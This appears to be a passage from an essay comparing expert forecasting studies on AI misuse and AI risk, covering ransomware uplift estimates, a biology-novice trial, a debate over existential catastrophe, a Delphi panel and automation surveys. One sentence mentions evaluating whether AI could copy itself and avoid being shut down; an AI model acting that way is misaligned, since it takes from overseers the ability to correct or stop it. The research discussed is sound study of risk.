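SaferAI's next study described the criminals more fully. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts about groups of roughly ten people, each with about $1 million. The groups attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The experts estimated how many groups there would be, how often they would attack, how likely they were to succeed at each stage, and how much damage they would do. They answered in their own time, met for a discussion led by superforecasters, and answered again.

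Estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, than for probabilities. Estimates of quantities also varied more as the model's hypothetical abilities increased, perhaps because the experts were less sure what a very capable model would mean in practice. The scale could also explain some of the variation, since quantities, like the jurors' dollar awards, have no upper limit.

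One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, which would mean the model made things much harder for the criminals. The researchers think this person probably ignored the baseline. If so, printing it in the question was not enough to make every expert use it. Another expert gave the same answer for a particular factor no matter which task the model could solve. This expert may have been careless, or may have sincerely believed that the tasks were irrelevant to that factor.

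The study's appendix summarizes the experts' reasons, which in several places seem to be about different cases. Some experts argued that a model would help the weaker groups and so raise the average chance of success. Others replied that any established group at this level must already be skilled. The experts also noted that weaker groups might count for less in that average if they carried out fewer attacks.

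This leaves two ways to average uplift: across groups or across attacks. Suppose five strong groups carry out 80% of attacks and five weak groups carry out the other 20%. If a model raises the weak groups' success rate from 40% to 60% and doesn't help the strong ones, the average success rate rises by 10 points across groups but only 4 points across attacks. Two experts with identical forecasts could therefore report different uplift, even after reading the same detailed description.

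A similar difficulty arose with lateral movement, the stage at which attackers move from one computer to others on the network. They can do this by exploiting software flaws or by tricking employees. The experts thought that even a fairly weak model might help attackers trick employees, but that only a strong one would help them exploit software flaws. Some found it hard to give a single figure covering both routes, and the estimates for this stage varied widely. Specifying one route, or asking about each separately, might have removed some of that disagreement.

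The stage in which the criminals extract a payment produced some of the largest differences between experts' probabilities, and better wording would probably have helped less there. Experts disagreed about how AI abilities go together, specifically whether a model that was very good at coding would also be good at negotiating a ransom. Testing models' negotiating skills could help settle this.

Breaking a question into parts can make disagreement look larger. The expected damage here is the product of four estimates, so if one expert's figures are all twice another's, their totals differ by a factor of 16. But the experts can see which estimates cause the difference. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing such numbers, though they don't yet recommend using the exact values for decisions.

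The researchers also ran the exercise with five simulated experts, all copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to take on different professional backgrounds. Their answers varied less than the human experts' did. But copies of one model are likely to interpret a vague phrase in much the same way and may share the same mistakes, so the smaller variation isn't evidence that the question was clear.

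Murray and colleagues don't report a comparison of the spread before and after the human discussion. Their study shows that differing assumptions persisted even with a more detailed scenario, but it doesn't show how much disagreement the extra detail removed.

### Forecasts that met a result

Forecasts of a laboratory trial can be checked once the trial ends. In 2025 Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the trial that gave novices eight weeks to complete three core biology tasks. Before the results were known, respondents predicted what percentage of novices would finish all three tasks with and without language models.

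The median prediction was 12% for novices who had only the internet and 27% for those who also had language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists' predictions were furthest from the result, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

All of these people were predicting the same countable outcome on the same named tasks, so most of their disagreement was probably substantive. Virologists, for example, may have underestimated how hard their everyday work is for a beginner. But the survey can't rule out that they pictured a more lenient test, or more help than the minimal instructions participants received.

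Which group seemed to expect more uplift depends on whether the change is measured in relative or absolute terms. Between the two conditions, the superforecasters' median doubled, while the virologists' rose by a third. The virologists' median rose slightly more in percentage points, by 10 compared with 8 for the superforecasters.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered another survey, after learning the results and seeing one another's forecasts. Their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 covered a notably narrower range than before. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

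The respondents also predicted the results of repeating the trial with 2026 models. The middle half of their answers for the group with language models ranged only from 6% to 7.5%, just above the result they had been shown.

At least four things could have brought the forecasts together:

- The result was new evidence. Anyone who had expected a quarter of novices to succeed with language models now had a good reason to think again.
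- People may have learned from the other forecasts, or simply deferred to them.
- The result may have clarified the question. Someone who learns that about one novice in twenty finished also gets a better idea of how demanding the tasks and pass marks were.
- Twelve people didn't return. If they had held unusual views, the range would have narrowed without anybody changing their mind.

Parry and colleagues can't separate these effects, because the respondents who returned had received both the results and the forecasts. They could have given one group only the results, another only the forecasts, and a third a fuller description of the tasks with no new evidence. The third group's answers would have shown how much disagreement clarification removes by itself.

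The original survey also suggests that agreement about uplift wouldn't produce agreement about harm. The middle half of all the outbreak estimates spanned a 200-fold range. Among the 15 people who had most accurately predicted what novices could do in the laboratory trial, the middle half ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, still a 72-fold range. Most of their disagreement about outbreaks must therefore have come from something other than uplift. They may have disagreed, for example, about how many people want to cause an outbreak or how often laboratories have accidents.

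### A gap that survived eight weeks of debate

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people with opposite views on AI risk could find out why they disagreed. It used an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to identify what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists, and 11 "skeptics", most of them superforecasters. The forecasts predate today's models and are weak evidence about current risk, but the project remains one of the most thorough attempts to find the source of such a disagreement.

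Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars. This definition leaves little room for different readings of "catastrophe", although people might still disagree about when AI counts as the cause.

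Over eight weeks, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics. During that time, participants read, debated online and talked on video calls. The concerned spent a median of 31 hours on this and the skeptics 80.

Some of the small convergence had causes outside the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

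Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, and both had the same written definition from the start. But the organizers chose participants for their strong disagreement, so typical experts might have started closer together or converged more.

The two groups were much closer on the probability that, within 1,000 years, AI would cause extinction, halve the human population, or lower average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The median estimate was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the skeptics.

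The original dispute was substantive, even though the two sides agreed on the new question. Neither side had withdrawn its forecast, and 20% and 0.12% remained incompatible under a definition that both had accepted. They could agree on the new question because it covered a much longer period and more kinds of harm, just as two people can agree that it will probably rain this month and still disagree about whether it will rain this afternoon.

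Part of the difference was timing. The concerned participants put most of their probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs more evenly over the 1,000 years. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Timing may not explain everything, though. If the skeptics' 30% were spread evenly, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, which is 19 times their estimate for existential catastrophe. So they must also have expected most of the harm to be less severe than extinction or permanent collapse, or thought this century was safer than later ones.

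A vaguer question could have hidden the gap, because many people on both sides might have said yes if asked whether AI was a serious danger to humanity. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. These skeptics disagreed with the concerned group about what would happen, but may have agreed with it about how much risk was too much.

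The participants didn't expect evidence to settle the matter soon. They proposed questions that would be answered by 2030 and estimated how much each answer would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, who were 22.7 percentage points apart, the answer was expected to narrow the gap by about 1.2 points. So a disagreement can be substantive and still remain after any research likely to arrive in time for a decision.

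A journal version of the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, with a subtitle that refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

### What three rounds left unsettled

A much larger panel provides evidence on which kinds of disagreement remain after people have seen one another's reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, run between September and November 2025. The study had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them. After each of the first two rounds, participants saw the panel's answers and written reasons and could revise their own.

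Saeri and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of disagreement among experts. They consider disagreement over who was most vulnerable to AI risks largely empirical, because better evidence about who is exposed could in principle resolve it, and disagreement over who was responsible for dealing with the risks largely normative. For example, whether a company that supplies computing power shares the blame for harm depends on how much weight a person gives to distant causes, which more data won't settle. In the terms used for uplift, the first kind is substantive and the second is evaluative.

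This classification seems sensible, but it is the researchers' interpretation, not a measurement. Some of the disagreement over responsibility may also have been definitional. The survey used a single rating to cover whether an actor should deal with a risk, whether it has the skills to do so, and whether it helps cause the harm. An expert thinking mainly of skills could rate a government lower than an expert thinking mainly of duty, even if they agreed on all three points. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask about the three separately.

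Experts agreed most about extreme cases. The panel reached the researchers' standard for consensus on 81% of the ratings whose median was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those whose median was "moderately vulnerable". "Moderately" may be the vaguer label. The scale also had options on both sides of "moderately vulnerable" but none above "extremely vulnerable", so experts had less room to disagree at the top.

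To compare such different risks, the study used a five-level severity scale, from negligible to catastrophic. Participants divided 100 percentage points among the levels to show how likely they thought each was by 2030. "Catastrophic" could mean more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

Before the survey, six experts thought aloud while trying out the scale so that the researchers could hear how they interpreted it. This pilot showed that the financial threshold for catastrophe, then $10 billion, was too low, because some AI-related risks already cost more than that each year. An expert could have put the chance of catastrophe close to 100% based on current losses alone. Raising the threshold to $100 billion would lower that estimate even if the expert's beliefs about AI risk stayed the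 same. Because "severe" losses still stopped at $10 billion, the change also left a loss of $50 billion in neither level.

The levels weren't equally bad across harms either. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. An expert who thought mainly about money could therefore have given a much higher probability of catastrophe than one who thought about deaths or democracy. The average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks, the category closest to uplift, was 21% if governments and companies took no additional measures against AI risks. That category covers both national weapons programmes and lone attackers, so experts may also have had different threats in mind.

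The 21% figure is hard to compare with estimates from other studies because the definitions differ. An earlier forecasting tournament set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths, and its estimates of catastrophe by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The difference in definitions explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because Saeri and colleagues surveyed AI risk specialists, who tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

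Repeated rounds can't make up for a missing definition, as the survey's questions about risks to the welfare of AI systems show. The severity scale had no category for harm to an AI, and the instructions told participants to adapt the category for human and civil rights. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk. When rating responsibility, some thought of harm to AI systems and others of harm to people. The researchers left these ratings out of their main charts.

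Saeri and colleagues say that the Delphi method reduces "artificial disagreement" by letting people correct misunderstandings. But their article doesn't compare the spread of answers across the three rounds, so it doesn't show how much disagreement disappeared or whether correcting misunderstandings was the reason.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

A survey of AI researchers gives a better idea of how much wording alone can change forecasts, though it was about when AI will replace human labour, not about uplift. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the researchers' forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

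Jobs consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. The second date should be close to the first, and a gap of 69 years is hard to explain as a forecast about technology. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of jobs they would always want a human to do, even though the question was about what machines could do. The gap was even larger in the previous year's survey, where the dates were 2060 and 2164.

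Members of a panel that discussed "full automation" without defining it could therefore give forecasts decades apart only because they defined it differently. But the survey doesn't show that such confusion is common, because AI Impacts wrote both versions deliberately and respondents didn't have to guess which one it meant.

Both versions were also fairly precise, so precision alone doesn't ensure consistent answers to different wordings of nearly the same question. In a survey on uplift, an interviewer could ask half of a large panel how many novices will complete a whole procedure, and the other half how many will complete each step. If the two halves' answers implied very different chances of success, the interviewer would know not to rely on either wording alone.

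| Study | What the organizers sharpened or added | What happened to the answers | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, pilot, easiest task | A shared baseline and a short discussion | Standard deviation fell from 17.9 to 1.7 points | One expert's unexplained revision, deference, or staying close to the baseline |
| Murray and colleagues, pilot, harder tasks | The same | Spread fell somewhat on two tasks and rose slightly on two | The groups never debated each other, and may have differed from the start |
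| Murray and colleagues, nine experts | A detailed attacker and separate steps | Quantities varied much more than probabilities, and some assumptions still differed | Quantities have no upper limit, and experts may have been unsure what stronger models could do |
| Parry and colleagues, 77 forecasters | Trial results and other people's forecasts | Outbreak estimates covered a narrower range | New evidence, conformity, a clearer picture of the tasks, or the 12 people who left |
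| Rosenberg and colleagues, catastrophe by 2100 | An exact definition from the start, then eight weeks of debate | 25% and 0.10% became 20% and 0.12% | Some participants were responding to news from outside the project |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, wider harms | A different question, covering 1,000 years | 40% and 30% | More time and more kinds of harm, with the original gap unresolved |
| Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts | Written definitions, a severity scale and three rounds | Agreement on many extreme ratings, much less on moderate ones | Vague labels, uneven severity levels and combined ratings |
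| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Two definitions of full automation, for different people | 2047 and 2116 | The wordings may bring different kinds of work to mind |
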